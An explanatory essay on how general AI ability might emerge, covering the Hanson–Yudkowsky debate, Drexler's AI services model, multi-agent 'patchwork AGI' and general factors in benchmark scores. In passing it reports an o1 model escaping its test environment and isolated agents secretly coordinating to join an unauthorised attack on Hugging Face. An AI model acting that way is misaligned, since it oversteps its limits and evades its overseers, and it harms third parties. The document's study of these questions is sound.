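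This works well for earthquakes, because we have long records of them and one more event hardly affects the average. AI has a much shorter record, so one event can matter more. Suppose an advance like AlphaGo Zero had a 10% chance of happening within five years on Hanson's view and a 40% chance on Yudkowsky's. One such advance would quadruple the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, and two independent ones would multiply them by 16. The figures are invented, but they show that Hanson's reply depends on AlphaGo Zero having been almost as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's.

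Yudkowsky criticized Hanson's stance in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, asking "what changes your mind short of the world actually ending". He worried that if Hanson was wrong, people might not find out in time. The criticism was a little unfair, because Hanson did name things that would change his mind, including a second big lump and unusually concentrated citations. But citations are only distantly related to what Yudkowsky was worried about. A reader of their exchange suggested a more direct test, checking whether AI systems kept gaining ability over many years without becoming more complex.

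### How the view fared against deep learning

GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, soon became a candidate for the second lump. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it applied equally well to them. Both were standard transformers trained with enormous computing power, and they beat many specialised programs after seeing only a few examples of a task, with no further training. *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from the technology think tank Antikythera, treats the move from narrow systems to general sequence prediction as the one real step change in recent AI, with steady gains afterwards.

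GPT-3 counts against part of what Hanson believed about architecture. He expected broad ability to come from a growing library of modules that many teams would write, sell and combine, and this was a mistake. GPT-3's developers trained one network on a huge amount of text, and it could do some grammar, translation and arithmetic without a separate module for each. Another of his claims has held up fairly well. He said that in nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the mid-1990s, he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and several rival designs now perform about as well as transformers.

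Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow even if, as a defender could say, training creates the modules inside the network. If one training procedure builds thousands of modules, an engineer who improves the procedure can improve thousands of modules at once. The training procedure would then be a single place to improve intelligence, which Hanson said didn't exist.

Progress since GPT-3 fits Hanson's view better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes rather than a few big ones. Others attribute most of the gain to far more computing power, with a lot of engineering to make use of it. Neither account involves a major new insight. The second also fits Hanson's 2014 claim that good software ideas mostly have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them. Neural networks, for example, were decades old by the time they became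 powerful.

Hanson also argued that an AI system needs a lot of knowledge in addition to a good design. In the 2008 debate he defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team wrote down common-sense facts by hand for a computer to reason with. Hanson agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. He was right about the amount of knowledge required. LLMs became broadly capable only after training on an enormous quantity of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Our accumulated skills, which Yudkowsky dismissed in 2017 as "crap", turned out to be the most useful thing anyone had for training a general system.

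However, developers didn't have to enter the knowledge by hand, as Lenat's team had done. A single training run takes in more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. The assumption that Yudkowsky told Hanson's side to write down has therefore failed for most written knowledge. It might still be true of knowledge that nobody has recorded, because each skill may need its own data project, as in Byrnes's restaurant example.

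Hanson's forecast that no small project would suddenly overtake the world has held so far. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, other companies built on it, and several of them now have models of similar ability. Hanson had expected innovations to spread roughly like this, though more through sales than publication. Training a leading model also costs far more than a small team could afford. But this is a weak test of Yudkowsky's view, because the intelligence explosion he predicts begins only when an AI can do much of the work of improving AI. In 2023 Hanson himself wrote that a model trained to predict text couldn't even attempt a foom without high competence in designing and testing new architectures, so both sides can watch for that ability.

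Hanson's worst forecasts were about timing. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away. He also thought people would probably create ems, computer copies of particular human brains, before they could write software as capable as a person. Nobody has come close to making an em, but in 2025 *A Definition of AGI* put GPT-5 more than halfway to its bar for general AI.

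The error came partly from his method. He had asked researchers how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that rate, the remaining work would take roughly two to four centuries. The calculation assumed that each subfield would continue at its own pace, as it would if progress depended on separate tools. It did not allow for one training method that would speed up most subfields at once.

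## Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Hanson expected broad ability to come from thousands of modules that many firms would build and trade, but he left open how they would work together. Drexler's report supplies a design he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He argues that a large enough set of services could do anything one general-purpose machine could do, so nobody would need to build the machine.

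Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report soon after it came out, defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task, with limits on what it produces, what resources it uses and how long it takes. These limits don't restrict what the system knows. Drexler's main example is translation, where the system takes in one text, returns another and is then finished. To translate superbly, it might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would have no use for plans that extend beyond the translation.

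Drexler thinks training reinforces these limits. Developers favour systems that do a task well and efficiently, so a system that uses computing power for anything else is at a disadvantage. He therefore expects stronger optimisation to make a system more focused on its task.

### How the services would fit together

Drexler separates the systems that do jobs from the systems that build them. A translation system doesn't need the tools used to build it, and its developers can spend far more computing power on building it than it uses on any single text. This separation also lets the developers of self-driving cars test each fixed version before any car receives it. AI research is a set of tasks that services can take over, so AI could improve without any system rewriting itself.

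Drexler also expects complex AI to have high-level services that pass work to narrower ones, much as a company that designs chemical plants employs chemists and accountants. The chemists and accountants never learn each other's work, and their managers need only part of what each of them knows.

He pictures general ability as a tiled floor. Each point on the floor is a possible task, with similar tasks close together, and each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap is a task that no service can do yet. Drexler suggests that engineers could build something like this, because neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. If *t* is the vector for a task and *s* the vector for a service, a common measure of how close they are is:

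similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The similarity of two vectors can be measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and usually near 0 for two random vectors with many dimensions. A dispatcher could turn a request into a vector and send the request to the service whose vector is nearest. When Drexler wrote, an algorithm could already find about 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

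A request that no existing service can handle would go to a slower service that can train a new one for the purpose. AI research services could also look for new training methods. The services can therefore become general as a group even if each one stays narrow.

In Drexler's scheme, agency is an optional feature that people pay for when a task calls for it. A customer might order a warehouse robot that plans its own routes, because the job needs quick, independent action, but order a translator that doesn't act on its own.

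### Designing an aircraft bracket

Suppose an aircraft maker wants a lighter bracket to hold a pipe inside a wing. Drexler sketches a general scheme for engineering design that would handle the request as follows.

An engineer describes the bracket to a conversational service in words and sketches. The service asks how hot the part will get and whether mechanics must be able to reach behind it. The engineer decides what she wants at this stage, and the questions may change her mind. Another service turns the conversation into a formal specification, with loads, a maximum weight and a list of permitted alloys, and she corrects it.

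In the next stage, which needs no human, one service proposes shapes, another simulates the stresses on them, and a third scores the results, including on requirements that nobody thought to write down. The services repeat this thousands of times and store useful designs in a shared library. Rival services then look for faults in the best candidates.

The engineer receives several options. One bracket saves 300 grams but needs expensive titanium, while another saves 200 grams and any machine shop can make it. She chooses one, regulators decide whether to certify it, and the company decides whether to install it. Developers later use mechanics' reports to improve the design services.

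Drexler points out that human engineers already divide design work in much this way. A single agent would have to do the same tasks, and combining them in one system would only make them harder to see.

The scheme could go wrong if the design service learned to push the engineer towards a particular option. Drexler proposes scoring each option by its expected result *if she chose it*. That score doesn't depend on how likely she is to choose the option, so the service gains nothing by persuading her. He admits that in a competitive market the most appealing adviser may still beat the most honest one.

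Drexler also responds to the worry that human decisions would slow everything down. He argues that people cause delays when they take part in the work, but they can instead set its goals and monitor it from outside. He expects AI to take direct control of fast tactical tasks, such as missile guidance and financial trading. For strategy, he thinks a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people have time to choose between them.

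### Whether a unified agent would add anything

A unified agent, in this debate, is one system that can do nearly all mental work and pursue open-ended goals. Drexler argues that it would offer "no compelling value":

1. People value AI systems for the services they deliver.
2. No single service needs every ability.
3. Meeting new demands requires a way to create new services, and AI development services can provide it.
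4. So packing all these abilities into one agent would deliver nothing extra.

Drexler adds that separate services are easier to test and can check one another's work. He also argues that anyone able to build a self-improving agent would already have tools for building AI, and could use them to speed up ordinary development instead.

The claim about what people value leaves out customers who want an open-ended result. Someone may want, for example, a system that makes money with hardly any supervision. With a collection of bounded services, the customer would still have to decide what to do next, which may be the part they most want to hand over.

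In the discussion under Shah's summary of Drexler's report, Wei Dai argued that some people would have a compelling reason to build an agent if it might let them take over the world before anyone had prepared. Shah suspected Drexler would reply that an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai answered that Drexler would then have no need to discuss special defences against agents, as he does at length. Dai concluded that Drexler must expect a long delay between powerful services and powerful agents because he thinks agents require conceptual breakthroughs. Dai didn't see why they would, since a long-term planner would itself be one of the services and someone could connect it to the others.

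Shah shared some of Drexler's intuition. He noted that the methods of the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that it was unclear how they could produce a very long-term planner. So far Dai's expectation has held up better. Developers made the first LLM agents by adding a harness to an existing model, without waiting for a new theory of agency. But these agents don't plan over years, so Shah's point about very long horizons remains open.

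### Jobs that don't divide

Drexler's argument also depends on separate services matching a unified system's performance. Shah doubted they could, because end-to-end deep learning had beaten structured systems in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. In end-to-end learning, one network learns a whole task, from raw input to final output, instead of using parts that people designed. Shah therefore expected unified agents to outperform services at most tasks eventually, though services would come first because structured approaches need less computing power. Drexler answers that developers can train each service end to end and still build broad abilities by combining services.

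Combining AI services may be the hard part. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on his blog Thinking Complete, Ngo used his own post as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

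Ngo accepts that a general AI may have parts. He objects to the requirement that people specify the parts, or even understand them, because nobody knows enough about thinking to choose good ones. He says that if the parts don't need jobs that people can identify, we could call each lobe of the brain a service.

Drexler cites a translation system that Google researchers built from thousands of small networks, called experts, and a manager that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts came to specialise in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning, and the design allowed a model up to 1,000 times larger. Drexler rightly takes this as evidence that dividing labour is useful. But the example fits Ngo's view at least as well as Drexler's, because nobody assigned the specialities, and no customer could use one of the experts as a separate service or easily test it alone.

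Ngo also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, building them once in a single system may be more efficient. An unfamiliar job, he adds, would require an overseer to choose and coordinate the services. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long plans, so it would closely resemble the unified agent that Drexler hoped to avoid, with the services as its tools. If the overseer is itself made of bounded services, it is again unclear whether that arrangement can compete.

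Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report, was mildly persuaded by it. He worried that for requests such as curing cancer, having people check each narrower goal, as Drexler wants, might delay a cure by hours or by months. This unsettled him, although he couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would strongly favour an agent. He also thought that dividing software into modules matters less in machine learning than in ordinary programming. He suggested counting the separately trained networks in self-driving cars, and expected more than ten if Drexler was right. Tesla has since moved towards one network trained end to end, which counts against Drexler in one of his favourite examples.

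In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Drexler and his critics agree that the connections between services are easier to see and control than their insides, but disagree about how wide a range of tasks one service must cover to be efficient. Economists similarly ask whether a company should make a part itself or buy it. Making it is better when the part needs close coordination with the rest of the business, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars no longer share Marx's expectation that each industry would end up with one monopolist.

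Hanson also distinguishes lumpy tasks from lumpy innovation. Discoveries could arrive in small pieces while one huge system did most of the work, because splitting it up would be wasteful. The comparison with companies is helpful but imperfect, since firms divide labour partly because a person can learn only a few trades, whereas one network can learn from chemistry textbooks and tax law in the same training run. For AI, the more important limit on size may be the cost of running a large system.

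In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer known as Gwern criticizes the proposal to confine AI to giving information while people approve and carry out every action. He argues that such tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act for themselves and learn how to learn. For example, a program that only reads X-rays can do little with a blurred picture, but one that can also order another scan can get the information it needs. Drexler allows services that act, so this doesn't refute him directly. But it does challenge his idea that agency is optional, because if acting makes a system better at nearly everything, customers will nearly always pay for it.

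### One network for thousands of tasks

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single foundation model could later provide many of them.

Matthew Barnett revised the theory in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He had understood the report, perhaps not as Drexler intended, to say that developers would train a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest to automate. He argued that this made sense when training budgets were tiny but is extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes 10^25 calculations, because training one general model and then adapting it is much cheaper.

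Barnett illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task. A hundred tasks then cost $100 trillion, and companies automate them slowly, beginning with the most profitable. Now suppose that $999 billion of the cost goes on a general model that developers can adapt to any task for another $1 billion. With *n* tasks, the total in billions of dollars is:

total cost = 999 + n

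A hundred tasks now cost about $1.1 trillion, and the economy quickly goes from almost no automation to almost full automation. Barnett calls this one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

The conclusion depends on adaptation being cheap. If the general model and each adaptation cost $500 billion, a hundred tasks would cost about $50 trillion, and companies would again proceed one task at a time. Adaptation is cheap for much office work because the general model's training data already includes a great deal about it. Adaptation is likely to be much more expensive for jobs like running Byrnes's restaurant, and the skill-by-skill picture is more accurate for those jobs.

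Barnett accepted that generality comes in degrees, since each GPT model has been more general than the last. He guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. He expected a few firms to dominate because the initial cost is so high. He also expected flaws in a general model to spread to every system developers derive from it. Specialised AI would survive mainly because it is cheaper to run. A chief executive might want the most general model available, but a translation company would want a small one that is good enough.

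Barnett still credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed, arguing that copies of GPT-4 are identical, share the same memories and receive the same upgrades, and that three big laboratories had three big models, not an economy of interchangeable parts. Barnett replied that the copies didn't coordinate to pursue long-term goals, and that each was a bounded service of the sort Drexler described. The two were judging unity by different standards. The services no longer had separate origins, as the commenter said, but Barnett was right that a common origin doesn't make millions of copies into one agent.

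Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and said that LLM technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted well. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers give general models focused roles through further training and instructions. He had previously argued that a unified agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He accepted that LLMs weakened this argument significantly but not decisively, because they show that one system can have very broad abilities.

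Drexler also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that developers would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than groups of task-focused ones. He has kept this view in his later essays, which treat AI as a resource for people to organise. He had also begun to describe stable arrangements in which different models propose, criticise and carry out plans, an idea relevant to the agent networks researchers have proposed since 2025.

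### What general-purpose agents have changed

Agents now operate computers, research questions and write software for paying customers, so Drexler's claim that incentives to build agents are weak has done badly as a forecast. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

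However, Drexler was arguing mainly against agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually wants it to finish the job and stop, and an agent that does so is a service by Shah's definition. The demand for these products shows that people want broad competence in one system, but it is weaker evidence that they want a system with lasting goals of its own.

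Drexler's separation of development from use has held up better. Companies mostly test a fixed version of a model, release it and later replace it with a new one, even when the product is an agent. An agent that kept learning from its own work would make this separation less clear, because each copy could become different from the version the company tested.

Drexler's belief that competence doesn't require agency has also held up reasonably well. In 2019 Ngo noted that many researchers expected general AI to come from training agents in simulated worlds. LLMs instead acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting text, and developers added much of the agency afterwards. The same model can answer questions for one customer and run a long project for another. It is less clear whether agency will stay optional on the hardest tasks. The companion website argues that training AI to be more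 effective also tends to make it more driven.

One of its examples is also a problem for Drexler's idea that optimisation keeps a service within bounds. Drexler argued that a well-optimised system wouldn't waste effort on anything unrelated to its task. But OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and doing so was useful for its task. Optimisation can discourage distractions and still reward a system for overstepping its limits whenever that helps it finish the job, so somebody has to enforce those limits from outside.

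Drexler's forecast that senior people will keep making the strategic decisions depends less on technology. Ngo expected competition to gradually take those decisions away from them. He saw no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's advice or on the way another AI carries it out. The company might then combine its AI services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, according to Ngo, considered it more relevant than the other threats people discussed.

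## General ability spread across many cooperating systems

Ngo feared that a company would deliberately combine its AI services into one system, but general ability might also emerge without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility patchwork AGI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean a system that can do any task people routinely do. They think it may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. The idea is close to Drexler's services model, but a patchwork could form from agents that unrelated companies deployed for their own purposes.

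### How a patchwork would form

One example is a financial report produced by four agents. Agent A receives the request and hands the research to Agent B, which searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, analyses trends in the figures and news. Agent A then summarises the results. None of the four can produce the report alone, so the ability to analyse a company's finances belongs to the group.

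A group of cooperating agents can handle many kinds of task only if its members have complementary skills. Tomašev and colleagues expect companies to develop such agents without intending to. A harness designed for legal work, for example, may improve an agent's legal reasoning but make it worse at other jobs. Like Barnett, they also expect specialized agents to remain in use because they are cheaper.

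Each piece of work then has to reach an agent that can do it. An orchestrator like Agent A could assign the work, or agents might find each other through directories and buy the skills they lack. In both cases, the agents need a common way to communicate. Standards for this already exist, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another.

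The work of connecting agents matters as much as the technology. If a company needs a month of engineering to connect each outside agent, it will connect very few. If standards cut that work to almost nothing, the network of connected agents could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether patchwork AGI would arrive gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at choosing agents and tools. Its arrival might go unnoticed at first. They suggest watching for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough fields to count as general. They would still call the network patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did some of the narrow jobs, provided that the agents set the objectives.

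### What a team can reach

The hypothesis depends on agents being able to combine their skills without losing too much in the process. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate the two parts of that problem in an economic model. They describe each worker, human or AI, by a vector of three scores, for coding, writing and coordination. A coder has the scores (9, 1, 0.75) and a writer has (1, 9, 0.75). Competence depends on a team's average coding score *c* and average writing score *w*:

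L = 2 / (1/c + 1/w)

This average, called the harmonic mean, gives more weight to low scores. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. Together they average 5 in each skill, so their competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5, nearly three times what either has alone, although neither has learned anything.

Imas and colleagues define a group's capability envelope as the set of average profiles its workers can reach. For one coder and one writer, the envelope is the straight line between their two profiles, and a balanced team sits at its midpoint. If all the workers are copies of one AI model, the envelope is a single point. Adding copies can increase the team's output but not its competence. A patchwork therefore needs agents that differ in their training or at least their tools.

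Coordination decides how much a team gains or loses as it grows. If *m* is the number of workers and *k* their average coordination score, then:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(k−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off in large teams. The last term reduces output to account for keeping track of more colleagues, as long as *k* is below 1. For our coder and writer, *m* is 2, so the middle term is about 3.21 and the last about 0.76. Each produces 5 × 3.21 × 0.76, or about 12.2 units, compared with 3.6 alone. Two coders would produce 4.4 each, so most of the gain comes from the difference between the partners.

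Output per worker peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1−*k*) − 1. The best team has six members when *k* is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. Once *k* passes 1, there is no best size, because every extra worker makes the others more productive. Imas and colleagues call such workers supercooperative. Smooth improvement in a skill can therefore suddenly change how large an organisation should be.

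The paper calls its formula a little ad hoc and offers scenarios, not forecasts. Whether AI will ever pass 1 is an empirical question. The paper argues that it might, because copies of a model share the same internal representations and can hand over their complete working state, whereas a person has to summarise. But the paper also says that current AI teams coordinate badly. It cites research by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of LLM agents failed on 41–87% of tasks because they misunderstood one another, lost information in handovers or didn't check results properly.

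### Teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the financial report. It compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so larger teams had less computing per agent.

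On financial analysis, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time. A team in which an orchestrator assigned news, official filings and business operations to different agents succeeded 63.1% of the time. This supports Tomašev and colleagues' belief that dividing such work helps, but not their explanation. The single agent had all the tools, and the team's members all had the same skills. The team did better because its members could look in several places at once.

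On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39–70%. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, arranged six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. Across all the tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

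Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The threshold isn't exact. On office tasks, one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. But if the threshold roughly holds, teams will have an advantage on fewer tasks as models improve, and general ability could appear in a single model before it appears in a network.

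Those models had no special training in teamwork. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, provided some. They trained a model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board and received a common reward for the group's result. They then compared the team with a single agent, with a single agent that had to write as much as the whole team, and with eight agents that worked separately before a copy of the model chose the best answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

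| Task | Single agent | Team of up to eight specialists | Single agent, same amount of text | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Finding obscure facts | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The team beat the ordinary single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and by 3.6 points on average over all 16. On those 12, making the single agent write more recovered about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it matched the long-working single agent's scores in about a third of the time. It did no better on coding, where programmers usually have to agree on how the parts fit together.

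The training still made a difference. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which starts from the same base model, lost an average of 2.7 points when it worked as a team. This suggests that coordination is a separate skill that a model can learn, although Nemotron may simply have scored lower because the harness was unfamiliar. Zarov and colleagues' model also got better at organising work during training. For example, the share of projects in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%.

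Much larger teams can do more. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that had six hours for each of five demanding software tasks. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, eight passed 20.7%, and 128 passed 28.8%. On one task, based on the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128, but using eight times as many agents (1,024) raised it only to 55.1%. The experiment limited time but not computing power, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from extra work.

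Teams can also become too big. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments with older models in which performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew, while the text they produced grew with the square of that number. Text grows this way when every agent has to read every other agent's messages, since ten agents have 90 such links and a hundred have 9,900. Whether a fixed budget is better spent on one agent or many therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish in each case. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this choice.

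Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that human groups achieve more than individuals because people can work in parallel and can specialise. They note that AI teams often benefit only from working in parallel, because their specialists are usually the same general model with different instructions. They regard it as an open question whether such teams can achieve synergy that depends on diversity.

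Agents sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This makes it more plausible that a patchwork could form without a central orchestrator. But Imas and colleagues cite the case as an example of poor coordination, because the agents organised themselves around false beliefs about how the tests would be graded.

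### Coordination as the missing layer

Perhaps AI systems already have most of the skills they need and lack only something to organise them. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that LLMs are vast stores of patterns, and that the main obstacle to AGI is the lack of a layer that controls how they use those patterns. This resembles the missing-gear version of a unifying ingredient. Chang's layer would coordinate teams of models, but it would also control a single model.

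He divides the layer into four levels:

1. Connecting a request to the right patterns.
2. Checking that the reasoning supports the answer.
3. Remembering commitments and undoing mistakes.
4. Managing several agents and deciding when to answer, revise or refuse.

Chang thinks small changes in control can cause abrupt changes in behaviour. He gave models two sums in which the minus sign meant plus, such as 7 − 4 = 11, then asked for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested switched from 5 to 11. In his account, a model compares the rule it learned in training with the rule the examples suggest, and follows whichever has more support after a penalty for extra context. This switch concerns which rule a model applies to one sum, so it is little evidence that competence would jump across many fields.

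He also tested whether models gave in to false hints in mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 did so 11.4% of the time, compared with 0% for the much weaker GPT-3.5, which he thinks wasn't coherent enough to justify the wrong answers. He added a separate judge that checked whether the model's answer followed from its own reasoning and, if not, made it try again. The rate fell to zero, and the system still accepted 88% of correct hints. He used only 100 problems, and one answer to each can't produce a rate of 11.4%, so it is unclear what he counted. Even if the results hold, the judge fixed one fault and did not make the model more general.

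Chang makes a specific prediction that could prove him wrong. Leading models do well on questions about what happened in a situation and badly on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. He predicts that more scaling or reinforcement learning alone, without a separate coordination layer, won't bring any model's two scores within 10 points of each other. He accepts that such a layer couldn't supply knowledge the model never learned.

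### What a coordination threshold would mean

Suppose someone adds a better orchestrator to a network of specialists, and the network can suddenly do most of the tasks it used to fail. The piecemeal view would correctly describe what the network's general ability consists of, since the specialists gained their skills separately, but not how that ability arrived, since one addition produced most of the gain. Defenders of the view couldn't reply that orchestration is just another skill, because a skill that improves almost all the others is what their opponents mean by a unifying ingredient.

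Chang's layer would be a less clear counterexample to the skill-by-skill view. Engineers could build its four levels separately, and if each one improved some tasks by itself, ability would still be accumulating step by step. The layer would count as a threshold only if the levels did little until all four were in place.

The threshold in Imas and colleagues' model is different again, because coordination affects how well a team grows but not how competent it is. If a network of poor writers became supercooperative, it would be very large and productive, but its members would still write poorly. The economy could therefore change abruptly without any jump in generality.

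The team experiments show little sign of a threshold so far, since teams gained on some tasks and lost on others. But the main experiments used teams made of copies of one model, and the envelope model predicts no gain in competence for such teams. The results are much weaker evidence about a patchwork of agents with different training, which would have the most to gain from a better orchestrator.

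## What a general factor in test scores does and does not show

AI models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI) usually do well on most others, and a single number, which statisticians call a general factor, can summarise most of the differences between models. A general factor could come from a unifying ingredient behind the models' skills, but independent skills can also produce one, as Hanson believed and a psychologist showed more than a century ago.

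### From correlations to a single factor

Two tests correlate positively if models that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other. A correlation of 0 means there is no such tendency, and 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together.

The usual way to summarise many correlations is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one model to the next. Suppose many models take a maths test and a coding test, and their scores on the two correlate at 0.6. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the sum of the two scores captures 80% of the total variance and the difference between them captures the other 20%. The models therefore differ mainly in how well they do on both tests overall, and less in whether they do better on one than the other.

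If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

When *r* is zero, the share is 1/*k*, which is half for two tests and a tenth for ten. A large share is therefore less impressive when there are few tests.

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it first separates the variation each test shares with the other tests from the variation specific to that test, and then divides only the shared variation among the factors. Percentages of variance from the two methods therefore aren't directly comparable.

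In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. He explained this with a single underlying ability, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. In his model, a person's score on a test is their *g* multiplied by the test's loading, plus something specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so two tests with loadings of 0.63 correlate at about 0.4.

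In human tests, the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes two interpretations of this figure. *g* could be a real attribute that causes people's scores, or it could be a result of the scores, as a price index is a result of prices and doesn't cause them. Only the causal interpretation implies that someone whose *g* increased would do better on all the tests, and people who believe in a unifying ingredient need the same to be true of AI.

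### Thomson's random skills

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued that a general factor can appear in test scores even if there is no general ability. He thought the mind has many small elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, his model attracted little attention at the time because it was hard to understand, but a simple version has four steps.

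Suppose AI models differ in *N* independent skills, so a model's ability in one doesn't predict its ability in another. Ability in each skill has a variance of 1 across models. A model's score on a test is the sum of its abilities in *n* of these skills, chosen at random for that test.

1. The variances of independent skills add up, so each test has a variance of *n*.
2. A second test picks any given skill with probability *n*/*N*, so on average it shares *n*²/*N* skills with the first.
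3. Only shared skills make the two scores vary together, so the covariance of the tests is about *n*²/*N*.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

r ≈ (n²/N) / n = n/N

If there are 100 skills and each test uses 40, two tests share about 16 and correlate at about 0.4. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variance, which is well within the range for human test scores. Each of the other nine accounts for about 6%. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily mistake this dominant factor for an ability that all ten tests measure, when it is only a rough total of a model's strength across the 100 skills.

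If each test uses 79 of the 100 skills, the correlation is about 0.79. With twelve tests, the first component then takes about 81%.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the positive correlations between test scores as essentially a measurement artefact on this theory. They would disappear if each test measured only one attribute. Nobody seems able to write such tests, since even an arithmetic problem requires the reader to understand the question.

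The theory's weakness is that it specifies little about what the skills are, so a defender can attribute almost any positive correlation to overlap. High correlations also require a lot of overlap if the skills count about equally. A physics exam and a test of following formatting instructions probably don't share 79% of their skills. They could still correlate that strongly if a few shared skills, such as reading the question carefully, counted for much more than the rest.

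### Skills that help each other

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They argued that abilities can start out independent and become correlated because they help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In their model, each ability eventually reaches a level equal to its own limit plus contributions from the others. Suppose reading and vocabulary have independent and equally variable limits, and each gains 0.3 points for every point of the other. Their final levels correlate at:

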